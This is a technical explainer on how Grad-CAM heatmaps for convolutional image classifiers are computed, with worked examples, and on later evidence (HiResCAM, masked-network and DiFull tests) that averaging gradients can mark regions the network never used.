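# How Grad-CAM heatmaps depend on the chosen layer and class score, and what they miss

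## What Grad-CAM computes

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is a method for explaining the decisions of image classifiers. It takes a trained network, an image and a class, and produces a heatmap, which is a coarse grid of numbers with high values where the method finds evidence for the class. The heatmap is usually laid over the image in colour. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Grad-CAM* as a generalisation of class activation mapping (CAM), an older technique that works only on networks of one particular design. Grad-CAM doesn't require changing or retraining the network, and it takes little more computation than an ordinary prediction. The first experiments used everyday photographs, and researchers now also use it on medical scans and other specialised data.

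### Convolutional networks and class scores

The classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which take an image as a stack of three grids of numbers, one for each colour, and transform it through a sequence of layers. A convolutional layer consists of filters, which are small blocks of weights, typically three rows by three columns. Each filter slides across the input, and at every position the layer multiplies the filter's weights by the numbers beneath them and adds up the products. These sums form a new grid, called the filter's feature map or channel, which has large values wherever the input contains the pattern that the filter matches.

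Birchfield (2026), in *Introduction to Computer Vision*, illustrates this with a hand-made edge filter, whose feature map for a picture of a square is bright along the square's edges. A layer in a trained network has hundreds of such filters, and training sets their weights. Since a filter has the same weights at every position, shifting the image by two pixels shifts the detections by two pixels. Feature maps therefore record where in the image a pattern occurred, and every method in the CAM family depends on that information.

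Two simpler operations sit between the convolutional layers. The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Without a nonlinear operation like this, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer. Pooling shrinks the feature maps, for instance by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block. Deeper layers tend to have more feature maps with fewer positions each, and each position depends on a larger region of the original image, called its receptive field.

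After the last convolutional layer comes the classification head, which turns the feature maps into one raw score per class. These raw scores are the logits. They can be any number, positive or negative, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{\exp(y^c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(y^{c'})}$$

Here $y^c$ is the logit of class $c$ and $p_c$ is its probability. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. In an example from the *Softmax Regression* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, the logit for "chicken" is 1.2 higher than the logit for "cat", so chicken is about 3.3 times as probable (0.69 against 0.21).

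The last ingredient is the gradient of a logit with respect to a number inside the network, which is the rate at which the logit changes when that number changes slightly. If raising one entry of a feature map by 0.01 raises the "cat" logit by 0.005, the gradient there is 0.5. A negative gradient means that raising the entry slightly would lower the logit. Backpropagation computes all these rates in one pass from the output backwards by applying the chain rule repeatedly. In training, it is used to compute how the network's error depends on the weights. Grad-CAM leaves the weights fixed and uses backpropagation to compute how one class's logit depends on the feature maps.

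### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, started from an earlier finding that convolutional units often behave as object detectors, although the training data do not give the objects' locations. The fully connected layers that usually perform the classification lose this ability to locate objects. In these layers, every output has a separate weight for every position of every feature map.

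Their remedy was a simpler head. Global average pooling replaces each feature map with its mean, so that 1,024 maps become 1,024 numbers, and one linear layer turns those numbers into logits. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ for the number of positions in a map, and $w_k^c$ for the weight that connects the mean of map $k$ to class $c$. The logit is then

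$$y^c = \sum_k w_k^c \,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} \;=\; \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\,\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}.$$

The second form only swaps the order of the sums, but it rewrites the logit as an average over positions. What each position contributes is the class activation map:

$$L^c_{\text{CAM}}(i,j)=\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}$$

The mean of this map equals the logit, because Zhou and colleagues set the constant term of the last layer to zero, since it had little or no effect on classification. CAM therefore divides the score exactly among the positions, without any estimation. A position with a value of 3 contributed three times as much to the score as a position with a value of 1. Enlarging the map to the size of the image shows which part of the photograph each position corresponds to.

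The swap requires global average pooling because each channel must have one weight that holds at all positions, with nothing nonlinear between the feature maps and the logit. A head with several fully connected layers has no single $w_k^c$ for each channel, because the channel's weights differ by position and ReLUs intervene before the score. The pooling also affects training, since a high average requires high values across the whole object, whereas a high maximum requires only one telling part. Zhou and colleagues tested this by training the same network both ways. Localisation error was 56.40% with average pooling and 57.78% with max pooling, at nearly the same classification accuracy.

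CAM requires modifying the network. Zhou and colleagues removed the last layers of three classifiers, AlexNet, VGGnet and GoogLeNet, added a new convolutional layer with the pooled head, and trained the result further on the 1.3 million training images of the ImageNet challenge, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. VGGnet's classification error rose from 31.2% to 33.4% and GoogLeNet's from 31.9% to 35.0%. AlexNet's error rose by 8.5 percentage points, but adding two more convolutional layers reversed most of the increase. For someone auditing a classifier already in use, a bigger problem is that the map explains the modified network, not the one that made the decision.

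### The Grad-CAM calculation

Grad-CAM computes its weights from gradients, so it works with any differentiable head. The user picks a class $c$ and a target layer, whose feature maps will make up the heatmap. The network processes the image and produces the logit $y^c$, the class's score before the softmax. Backpropagating from this logit to the target layer gives the gradient $\partial y^c/\partial A^k_{ij}$ for every position of every feature map. For the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, the version of VGGnet used in most of the original experiments, this produces 512 grids of 14 by 14 gradients, or about 100,000 numbers.

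The next step reduces each grid of gradients to its mean. This is the channel weight:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

A positive channel weight means that, on average over the positions, larger values in the channel would raise the logit. Grad-CAM then multiplies each feature map as a whole by its channel weight, adds up the results position by position, and applies a ReLU:

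$$L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The result is a grid of the same size as the feature maps. Normalisation rescales its values to lie between 0 and 1, and upsampling enlarges it to the size of the image, usually by bilinear interpolation, which fills in new pixels with weighted averages of the nearest grid values. Upsampling creates much of the soft, rounded look of a typical Grad-CAM heatmap. When a 14 by 14 map covers a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, each block of 16 by 16 pixels has one computed value, and interpolation produces the smooth transitions between these values.

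On a network built for CAM, the normalised heatmaps from the two methods differ only by Grad-CAM's ReLU. The gradient of the logit is $w_k^c/Z$ at every position of channel $k$, so averaging leaves it unchanged, and normalisation removes the constant factor $1/Z$. The journal version of Selvaraju's *Grad-CAM* (2016) reports matching localisation errors for the two methods on GoogLeNet, which already ends in global average pooling: 60.09% with one guess at the class and 49.34% with five. On other networks, the gradients vary across positions within a channel, and their mean is a summary. Selvaraju and colleagues call the channel weight a "partial linearization" of the part of the network after the target layer, since it approximates that part as linear, with one slope per channel.

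Grad-CAM can use any output with a gradient as its score, including the probability of a caption or the score of an answer to a question about a picture. Selvaraju and colleagues asked a question-answering network "What color is the firehydrant?" and computed maps for several answers. The map for "red" highlighted the lower, red part of the hydrant, and the map for "yellow" highlighted its yellow cap. Both maps used the same image and network, so the difference came from the choice of score.

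### A worked example

Suppose that the target layer has two channels of two by two positions:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The first filter has found its pattern at the top left, the second at the bottom right. Suppose also that the gradient of the class's logit is 0.5 everywhere in the first channel and −0.25 everywhere in the second. The averages of constant gradients are the constants themselves, so the channel weights are 0.5 and −0.25, and the weighted sum is

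$$0.5\,A^1-0.25\,A^2=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&-0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The ReLU sets the negative entry to zero and leaves

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

After normalisation, the top-left value is 1 and the heatmap has one bright corner. The pattern at the bottom right counted against the class, but in the heatmap it looks the same as the two corners where neither filter found anything. If the head is linear with no constant term, the logit is 1.5, which is 2 in favour of the class minus 0.5 against it, and the heatmap shows only the positive contribution.

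Normalisation also removes the map's absolute scale. If the gradients had been 0.05 and −0.025, the logit would have been a tenth as large, but the heatmap would have looked exactly the same. Brightness in a normalised map can therefore be compared between places in one image, but it doesn't measure how strong the evidence was and can't be compared between images or classes.

Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because, they argue, those positions probably belong to other classes in the image. To show those positions, they reverse the sign of every gradient before averaging. The result, which they call a counterfactual explanation, maps the regions whose removal would make the network more confident in the class. In the example, the channel weights become −0.5 and 0.25, the sum has −2 at the top left and 0.5 at the bottom right, and after the ReLU only the bottom right remains.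 Anyone who suspects that something in the image lowered the class score can make this second map with very little extra computation. If the two maps are normalised separately, however, the 0.5 in the second will look as bright as the 2 in the first.

### Why the last convolutional layer

The formulas work for any convolutional layer, but Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last one as a compromise between meaning and position. Early layers detect edges and textures, which occur in objects of every kind, while deeper layers respond to larger and more specific patterns, such as parts of objects. The fully connected layers that follow no longer have positions, so the last convolutional layer is the deepest one whose features still have a location. When Selvaraju and colleagues moved the target layer towards the input, the maps became progressively worse at picking out the chosen class.

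### The original evidence

A heatmap can be judged on faithfulness or localisation. Faithfulness is how well the map shows what the network used, whether or not a person would have used it. Localisation is how well the map covers the object, or the lesion on a medical scan, that people have marked. A map can have one without the other. For example, if a network recognises a boat by the water around it, a faithful map will highlight the water and score badly on localisation. Selvaraju and colleagues tested both qualities, and their results from 2016 and 2017 established Grad-CAM's reputation.

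The Grad-CAM paper tested localisation on the ImageNet validation images with an unmodified VGG-16. Each predicted box enclosed the largest connected region above 15% of the map's maximum. An answer counted as correct only if the network named the right class and the box matched the one people had drawn. With one guess per image (top-1), the error was 56.51% for Grad-CAM and 57.20% for CAM. With five guesses, CAM had the lower error, 45.14% against 46.41% for Grad-CAM.

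| Method, on VGG-16 | Top-1 localisation error | Top-5 localisation error | Top-1 classification error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 56.51% | 46.41% | 30.38% |
| CAM (modified network) | 57.20% | 45.14% | 33.40% |
| Gradients at the pixels | 61.12% | 51.46% | 30.38% |
| c-MWP | 70.92% | 63.04% | 30.38% |

Grad-CAM's narrow top-1 win comes more from the classifier than from the maps. CAM's modified network misclassified more images, and each misclassification counts as a localisation failure, whatever the box. Dividing each method's localisation accuracy by its network's classification accuracy shows that, among correctly classified images, CAM's box matched in 64.3% of cases and Grad-CAM's in 62.5%. The result supports the practical claim that Grad-CAM comes close to CAM's localisation without modifying the network or reducing its classification accuracy, but it doesn't show that Grad-CAM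 locates objects better.

Selvaraju and colleagues also used this benchmark to test parts of the method, with a simpler setup in which Grad-CAM had an error of 59.65%. Leaving out the ReLU raised the error to 74.98%. Using each channel's largest gradient instead of the mean gave nearly the same error as the original, 59.96%. Using the absolute values of the gradients lowered the error to 58.19%, although the maps looked somewhat worse. Selvaraju and colleagues explain that most ImageNet images contain only one class, so the benchmark barely tests whether a map can tell classes apart. The same caution applies to the localisation figures in general.

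The pointing game tests localisation without requiring a bounding box. Given the name of an object in the image, it checks whether the highest point of the map falls on that object. Selvaraju and colleagues made it harder by computing maps for the network's five most probable classes, some of them absent from the image, and letting a method reject a class when the maximum of its map fell below a threshold. A correct rejection counted as a hit. Grad-CAM scored 70.58%, against 60.30% for c-MWP (contrastive marginal winning probability), a method that passes a probabilistic signal down through the network. The threshold has to be applied before normalisation, because normalisation gives every map with any positive value a maximum of 1, so the raw values are worth saving along with the picture.

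Both of these tests compare the map with human annotations. To test faithfulness, which Selvaraju and colleagues define as the ability "to accurately explain the function learned by the model", they needed a reference that came from the network itself, and they chose occlusion. This involves covering one patch at a time across the image, running the network again, and recording how much the class score changes. *Grad-CAM*, a short companion paper by Selvaraju, Das and colleagues (2016), explains that the goal was only local fidelity, which means the map has to be right about the network's behaviour near the given image, not about the network as a whole.

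Over 2,510 photographs from the PASCAL 2007 collection, the rank correlation between Grad-CAM maps and occlusion maps was 0.254. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two methods rank the regions of an image in the same order, and 0 would mean that their rankings are unrelated. The correlation was 0.208 for CAM, 0.220 for c-MWP, and 0.168 for guided backpropagation, which traces gradients to individual pixels. The paper concludes that Grad-CAM is more faithful than these baselines, and the comparison supports this. But 0.254 is a weak correlation, and a user who relied on the map to predict which patches mattered to the score would often be wrong.

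The paper also reports two studies with paid online workers. The workers saw Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the heatmap pixel by pixel with guided backpropagation to add fine detail, so the studies did not test the heatmap alone, although readers sometimes take them as evidence for it. In one study, 43 workers viewed explanations for images with two kinds of object and identified the explained class in 61.23% of cases, against 44.44% with guided backpropagation alone. In the other, 54 workers compared explanations from VGG-16 and the less accurate AlexNet on images that both had classified correctly, and on average they judged VGG-16 more reliable. Both studies measured what people can read from the pictures, not whether the pictures accurately reflect how the network works.

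A small experiment on bias makes a more persuasive case for using Grad-CAM at all. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine. The network did well on further images from that source but reached only 82% accuracy on a test set balanced by gender. Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After male nurses and female doctors were added, with the number of images per class unchanged, the retrained network reached 90%. The maps suggested that the network was relying on gender, and the count of training images and the retraining confirmed it.

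Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a cat and a dog so that VGG-16 classified it as "airliner" with a probability above 0.9999. The maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" still fell on the right animals, which the paper presents as robustness to adversarial noise. But the network now gave "boxer" a probability of about $10^{-20}$. Grad-CAM can evidently produce a clean, well-placed heatmap for a class even when the network gives that class almost no probability, so a map alone doesn't show that the network chose the class.

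A Grad-CAM map depends on three choices, whether the user makes them or accepts a software package's defaults: how to average the gradients, which layer to read, and which score to differentiate. Averaging is harmless on a network built for CAM. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) argues that on other networks, averaging removes any guarantee that the map shows the locations the network used. The layer limits the map's resolution and determines how specific its features are to the class. The score determines what the map is evidence for, and a map computed from one class's logit doesn't show whether the same regions also raised the logits of other classes.

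## Averaging the gradients: marking unused regions and missing used ones

Grad-CAM multiplies each feature map by a single channel weight, so a channel's contribution to the heatmap has the same pattern as its feature map, inverted if the weight is negative. But a fully connected layer in the classification head can weight each position differently. For example, a beak in the upper half of a picture can strongly raise the "parrot" score while a beak in the lower half has no effect. The gradients differ between the two places, but Grad-CAM averages them into one weight and applies it to both.

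Most relatives of Grad-CAM have the same limitation. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers on such methods and gives their common form as a weighted sum with one weight per feature map. Much of the work since 2016 has gone into better ways of computing that weight, but however it is computed, it is the same at every position in the map.

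### Two small examples

Suppose that the head is linear with no constant term, so that each position adds its activation times its gradient to the logit. Take one channel with these activations and gradients:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The filter detects its pattern in the top-left and bottom-right corners, but the head uses only the top-left one, which adds 3 to the logit. The mean gradient is 0.25, so Grad-CAM gives both corners a value of 0.75, which becomes 1 after normalisation. The heatmap therefore shows the unused corner as brightly as the used one.

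Averaging can also hide evidence:

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

Here the top-left corner adds 3 to the logit and the bottom-right corner subtracts 1, so the channel adds 2 in total. The gradients cancel, so the channel weight is zero and the map is blank. In a real network, hundreds of other channels contribute to the heatmap, so losing one rarely leaves it blank, but the heatmap still omits that channel's evidence.

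The mean also includes gradients at positions where the filter did not respond. If the two zeros at the top right and bottom left of the first gradient grid were −1, the channel would still add 3 to the logit, because the activations there are zero. But the mean gradient would fall to −0.25, and the ReLU would leave the map blank.

The size of the error has a simple formula. Write $G$ for the gradients of one channel, $\bar G$ and $\bar A$ for the means over the $Z$ positions, and $\text{cov}$ for the covariance. The channel adds $\sum_{i,j} G_{ij}A_{ij}$ to the logit, whereas the values that Grad-CAM assigns to it add up to $Z\bar G\bar A$. The difference is

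$$\sum_{i,j} G_{ij}A_{ij}-Z\,\bar G\,\bar A = Z\,\text{cov}(G,A).$$

Grad-CAM therefore gets a channel's total right only when gradients and activations are uncorrelated across positions. In the first example its total is 1.5 instead of 3, and in the second it is 0 instead of 2.

A variant called XGradCAM corrects the map's total but can still mark the wrong regions. It weights each channel by the channel's true total divided by the sum of its activations, which gives 0.5 in both examples. The first map has 1.5 in each corner, which adds up to the correct 3 but still marks the unused corner. The second map is no longer blank, but it shows 0.5 at the bottom right, where the pattern counted against the class.

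### Multiplying position by position

The remedy in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, by Rachel Draelos and Lawrence Carin, is to leave out the averaging. HiResCAM (high-resolution class activation mapping) multiplies each activation by the gradient at the same position and then sums over the channels:

$$L^c_{\text{HiResCAM}}(i,j)=\sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}$$

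A ReLU, normalisation and upsampling follow, as in Grad-CAM. For the first example, the formula gives 3 at the top left and 0 elsewhere. For the second, it gives 3 and −1, and the ReLU changes the −1 to 0. The calculation needs the same single backward pass as Grad-CAM, so in most software the change takes one line of code. Despite the name, the grid is no finer than Grad-CAM's, because both are the size of the target layer's feature maps.

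For a network that ends in one fully connected layer, Draelos and Carin prove that this map is exact at the last convolutional layer. Let $w^c_{k,ij}$ be the weight that connects position $(i,j)$ of channel $k$ to class $c$, and let $b^c$ be the constant term. The logit is

$$y^c = b^c+\sum_{i,j}\sum_k w^c_{k,ij}\,A^k_{ij}.$$

The gradient of the logit with respect to $A^k_{ij}$ is $w^c_{k,ij}$. The HiResCAM value at a position is therefore the inner sum, which the network adds up over positions to obtain the score. Before the ReLU, the map sums to the logit minus the constant term. Draelos and Carin compare this to reading a linear regression, where the product of a coefficient and an input is that input's share of the prediction. Grad-CAM replaces a channel's separate weights $w^c_{k,ij}$ with their mean, so the sum no longer matches the score.

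The proof doesn't extend to heads with several fully connected layers, because the ReLUs between the layers make the gradient valid only near the current activations. Suppose a head with one hidden unit computes the score $1-\text{ReLU}(1-x)$ from a feature-map entry $x$, and $x$ is 2. The score is 1 and the gradient is 0, so HiResCAM assigns nothing to that position. Yet setting $x$ to 0 would lower the score to 0, so the network did depend on the feature. The gradient misses this because it measures only the effect of small changes. Grad-CAM uses the same gradients and has the same problem. For sensitive applications, Draelos and Carin recommend either a network built for CAM or one with a single fully connected layer, explained with HiResCAM.

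One part of the guarantee does hold for every head. If no connection leads from a position in the target layer to the class score, the gradient there is exactly zero, and so is the HiResCAM value. Grad-CAM can give such a position a nonzero value, as the first example shows, and several experiments have used this difference.

### Photographs from PASCAL VOC

Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM and HiResCAM on PASCAL VOC 2012, a collection of photographs in which people have outlined objects of 20 classes. They used variants of two common networks, ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121, modified to end in one fully connected layer without global average pooling. For each class, they measured the distance between each method's map and a map of the locations the network had used. HiResCAM's distance was necessarily 0 for every class, because for these networks the map of used locations is the HiResCAM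 map. Grad-CAM's distance was never 0, and on the ResNet-34 variant it ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes.

Grad-CAM's heatmaps overlapped more with the outlined objects than HiResCAM's did. Draelos and Carin chose the best brightness threshold for each method, class and network, then measured the overlap between the bright region and the outlined object as a percentage of their combined area. Grad-CAM scored 31.8 against HiResCAM's 29.1 on the ResNet-34 variant, and 29.4 against 28.9 on the DenseNet-121 variant, where HiResCAM scored higher for nine of the 20 classes. A higher score means that a heatmap locates the object better, but it doesn't show whether the heatmap marks the regions the network used.

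Draelos and Carin suspected that averaging the gradients spreads the map beyond the regions the network used. Classifiers often rely on a small, distinctive part of an object, so a map that spreads too far can cover more of the object by accident. Draelos and Carin showed online workers pairs of maps, one from Grad-CAM and one from HiResCAM, for 250 combinations of image and class, without naming the methods, and collected 3,750 answers. The workers more often judged Grad-CAM's highlight to be bigger for 16 of the 20 classes, and smoother or rounder for all 20. For dogs, 71% of the answers called Grad-CAM's highlight bigger and 14% called HiResCAM's bigger.

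Averaging doesn't always enlarge the map. For potted plants, only 22% of the answers called Grad-CAM's highlight bigger, while 68% called HiResCAM's bigger. In one photograph, Grad-CAM highlighted only the plant, but HiResCAM showed that other parts of the scene had also raised the score. Someone using Grad-CAM's map to check whether the network relied on the background would have drawn the wrong conclusion. Assuming that Grad-CAM's highlight is always too large, and shrinking it by eye, would therefore not correct the fault.

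### A network with no access to the bottom of the image

The PASCAL VOC tests relied on the proof to identify what the network used. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, instead built a network that cannot use part of the image. They removed the last pooling layer from VGG-16, which left 14-by-14 feature maps before the three fully connected layers. In the first of those layers, they kept all the weights from the lower nine rows of every feature map at zero throughout training.

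The upper five rows remained connected, and their receptive fields reach well down into the image. Tracing these fields back to the pixels, Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that the lowest 54 of the 224 pixel rows, or 24% of the image, could not affect the output. After training on ImageNet, the network still reached a top-1 accuracy of 66.5%, against 71.5% for the same design without the mask. Taimeskhanov and colleagues attribute the small loss to ImageNet photographs usually being centred on their subject.

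They then made two sets of 100 test images, each image with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the unseen part. For STACK-MIX, they joined the upper part of one ImageNet photo to the lower part of another from the same class. This leaves a visible seam, so for STACK-GEN they used an image generator to make more natural pictures of one animal stacked on another.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues measure how much of a heatmap falls in the unseen region by dividing the norm of the map's bottom 54 rows by the norm of the whole map. The norm is the square root of the sum of squared values. The table gives this ratio as a percentage, averaged over the images.

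| Method | What it multiplies the feature map by | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Mean gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | Weighted mean of the positive gradients | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| XGradCAM | Mean gradient, weighted by activation | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Score-CAM | Weight based on the class score when the map masks the image | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | Relative drop in the score without the channel | 21.0 | 20.8 |
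| Opti-CAM | Weight found by optimising the score of the masked image | 32.7 | 32.0 |
| Eigen-CAM | Weight from a principal component of the feature maps | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| HiResCAM | Separate gradient at each position | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The score is a ratio of norms, which is easy to misread as a share of the heatmap. A uniform map, which carries no information about position, would score about 49, because the unseen region is 24% of the image and the square root of 0.24 is 0.49. Grad-CAM's 22.7 is a little under half that. In a single map scoring 22.7, the unseen rows would hold about 5% of the sum of squares. Scores varied widely between images, with a standard deviation of 13.4 on STACK-MIX, so some maps scored near zero and others far above the average.

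Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM don't use gradients. They measure a channel's importance by rerunning the network on changed inputs or features, yet they still mark the unseen region about as much as Grad-CAM does. The fault is therefore in using a single weight per channel, however that weight is computed. Eigen-CAM scores worse than a uniform map, unsurprisingly, since it ignores both the class and the head.

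Grad-CAM could not have revealed the mask. The nine disconnected rows have zero gradients, so each channel's mean gradient over all 14 rows is 5/14 of its mean over the connected upper rows. Normalisation removes this factor because it is the same for every channel. The result is the same heatmap that Grad-CAM would draw if the head applied its average weights from those upper rows to the entire feature map.

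### The theorem on untrained networks

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove a result about a simpler network before training. It has one convolutional layer with $V$ filters, a ReLU, max pooling and one linear layer, and the weights from the lower half of the pooled feature maps are zero. The filters and the other weights are random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$. If $V$ is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at position $(i,j)$ satisfies

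$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{ij}\big]\;\ge\;\frac{V-20}{\sqrt V}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\,\lVert \mathbf m\rVert_2 .$$

Here $h\times w$ is the size of the feature maps, $h'\times w'$ is their size after pooling, and $\mathbf m$ is the patch of the image under the filter at that position. The bound depends on position only through the brightness of this patch. Grad-CAM's expected value is therefore positive wherever the image isn't black, including in the half of the image that the head cannot use.

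The theorem shows that Grad-CAM doesn't suppress unused regions, but it doesn't show that a particular map will highlight them. The expected value is an average over random networks, and Grad-CAM's final ReLU leaves no negative values to offset the positive ones. Reversing the sign of every weight in the linear layer reverses the sign of the sum before the ReLU, and both versions of the network are equally likely, so the map is positive at any given position in at most half of the random networks.

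Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that their theorem is also limited to untrained networks with a single linear layer. They defend the first restriction by citing work showing that some networks stay close to their initial weights during training, and the second by pointing out that a single linear layer has been the dominant design since ResNet. But a ResNet averages each feature map before that layer, so it has no position-specific weights to set to zero, and the theorem's network is closer to VGG. The evidence for trained networks comes from the masked VGG experiment.

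### A second image cut off from the output

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, run a similar test with a different construction, called DiFull. They arrange four photographs in a two-by-two grid and pass each one separately through the convolutional layers. Each photograph also has its own classification head, so the class score for the top-left photograph cannot depend on the other three. Any value that a heatmap for this score places on those three is wrong.

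The photographs at the top left and bottom right show the same class, so they activate many of the same channels, and a channel with a high weight brightens the map over both. Grad-CAM's maps concentrated on both corners, although only the top-left photograph could influence the score. If a map divides its brightness equally between the two, at most half of it can be in the right place.

Grad-CAM's maps were more accurate in an ordinary grid test, where all four photographs show different classes and a single head processes the whole grid. In that test, the photographs of other classes mostly activate channels that have low or negative weights for the class being explained. Grad-CAM can therefore separate a dog from a piano but still fail to separate a dog that affected the class score from one that didn't. This error is likely to occur in photographs with several objects of the same class.

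Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Ablation-CAM also marked both photographs. Layer-CAM, which keeps the positive gradient at each position instead of pooling, did not. The product of input and gradient did not either. At the last convolutional layer, this product is HiResCAM without the ReLU. The first experiments used VGG-11 and ResNet-18. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) repeated them on deeper networks, including VGG-19 and ResNet-152, with the same outcome in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*.

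DiFull may seem artificial, since no normal classifier processes the parts of an image separately. Rao and colleagues therefore added a milder version, DiPart, in which the convolutional layers process the whole grid and only the heads are separate. Each head can then pick up some information from across the borders, as far as its receptive fields reach. The results were very similar to those from DiFull. Both tests can identify only impossible attributions. They cannot show whether the map highlights the right part of the top-left photograph.

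### Networks on which averaging does no harm

The averaging fault can occur only if the classifier's head treats positions differently, and in many widely used classifiers it doesn't. If global average pooling and one linear layer follow the target layer, averaging leaves the gradients unchanged, and Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM then produces the same map as CAM and Grad-CAM, after the usual ReLU and normalisation. They name ResNets, DenseNets and GoogLeNet as examples of this design. The fault appeared on ResNets in the DiFull test only because DiFull replaced the pooling over the whole grid with separate pooling for each photograph, which made the gradients zero in three quarters of the grid.

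The three methods are equivalent only when applied to the direct input to the pooling. Cai (2025) points out in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* that a normalisation step and a ReLU usually come between the last convolutional layer and the pooling. The methods give the same result at the output of that ReLU. At the output of the convolution they differ, even in a ResNet, because the ReLU blocks the gradient at some positions and passes it at others.

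The difference was small in Cai's measurements on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Cai kept only the highlighted part of each image and measured how far the predicted class's probability fell. On ResNet-50, the average fall at the layer before the pooling was 13.84% for both Grad-CAM and HiResCAM. At the last convolution, it was 16.91% for Grad-CAM and 18.00% for HiResCAM. Explanations of a ResNet should therefore use the output of the final block, after its ReLU. Computing both maps is a quick check on the code, since they should agree at the correct layer apart from rounding error.

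Standard versions of ResNeXt, EfficientNet and MobileNet also pool their feature maps before a linear layer, so for many current image classifiers the fault disappears at this layer. It remains for VGG and AlexNet, for custom networks that flatten their feature maps into a fully connected layer, and generally for earlier layers of any network. It also affects segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel. A user typically explains the score of one region, and the gradients are concentrated around that region, but Grad-CAM applies their mean to the entire feature map. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) describes one fix, Seg-XRes-CAM, which extends the element-wise product to segmentation, and uses it as a baseline.

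### The costs of removing the average

Averaging the gradients does reduce noise. Cai analyses Grad-CAM and HiResCAM with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides a joint result among players according to what each one adds, averaged over every order in which they could join. If the positions of the feature map are the players and the head is approximated as linear, each position's Shapley value equals its HiResCAM value. But individual gradients in a deep network can be noisy or close to zero. By averaging them, Grad-CAM loses the exact division of the score but relies more on the feature maps, which Cai considers more dependable. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the same trade-off, in which HiResCAM restores faithfulness but makes the heatmap somewhat less smooth.

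On VGG-16, where the two methods differ, some of Cai's scores favour Grad-CAM. When only the highlighted part of the image remained, the class probability fell by 22.67% on average with Grad-CAM and 25.07% with HiResCAM. It rose in 29.99% of images with Grad-CAM and 27.72% with HiResCAM. These figures are weak evidence for averaging, because Grad-CAM's maps were brighter overall and so left more of the photograph visible. Cai warns that a useless map that highlights nearly every pixel scores almost perfectly on such measures.

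*Beyond Occlusion* (Krebs, Obdržálek and colleagues, 2025) compares faster replacements for occlusion in a study of prostate cancer. Occlusion took 3.3 days to explain the study's 87 tissue images. The replacements were HiResCAM, CAM, Grad-CAM++ and a method that propagates the score back to the pixels. The classifier is a VGG-16 with global max pooling and one linear layer, so the HiResCAM proof doesn't directly apply. The study didn't test plain Grad-CAM, but on this network it would give the CAM map without its negative values. Max pooling passes the gradient to only one position per channel, so the mean gradient, which is Grad-CAM's weight for each channel, is the final-layer weight divided by the number of positions.

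HiResCAM's maps agreed well with the occlusion maps, and Krebs and colleagues adopted the method, which cut the time to two hours. But CAM did better in a test that removed larger fractions of the highlighted tissue. A pathologist also compared both sets of maps and found that HiResCAM was more sensitive to certain cell patterns and produced "much more false positive labels". The pathologist was judging whether the highlighted tissue was cancerous, and even a faithful map would contain false positives if the classifier responded to harmless tissue. The study supports using HiResCAM as a quick substitute for occlusion on this classifier, but it doesn't settle which map a pathologist should prefer.

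In other applications the choice hardly matters. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026) applied both methods to classifiers that recognise malicious software from pictures of its code. The maps looked very similar, and the study kept only Grad-CAM for its measurements. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) adds more detail than HiResCAM does, by combining a channel weight with the positive gradient at each position and the local contrast of the feature map. Contrast may help bring out small structures, but it depends only on the feature map, so high contrast doesn't show that the head uses a feature.

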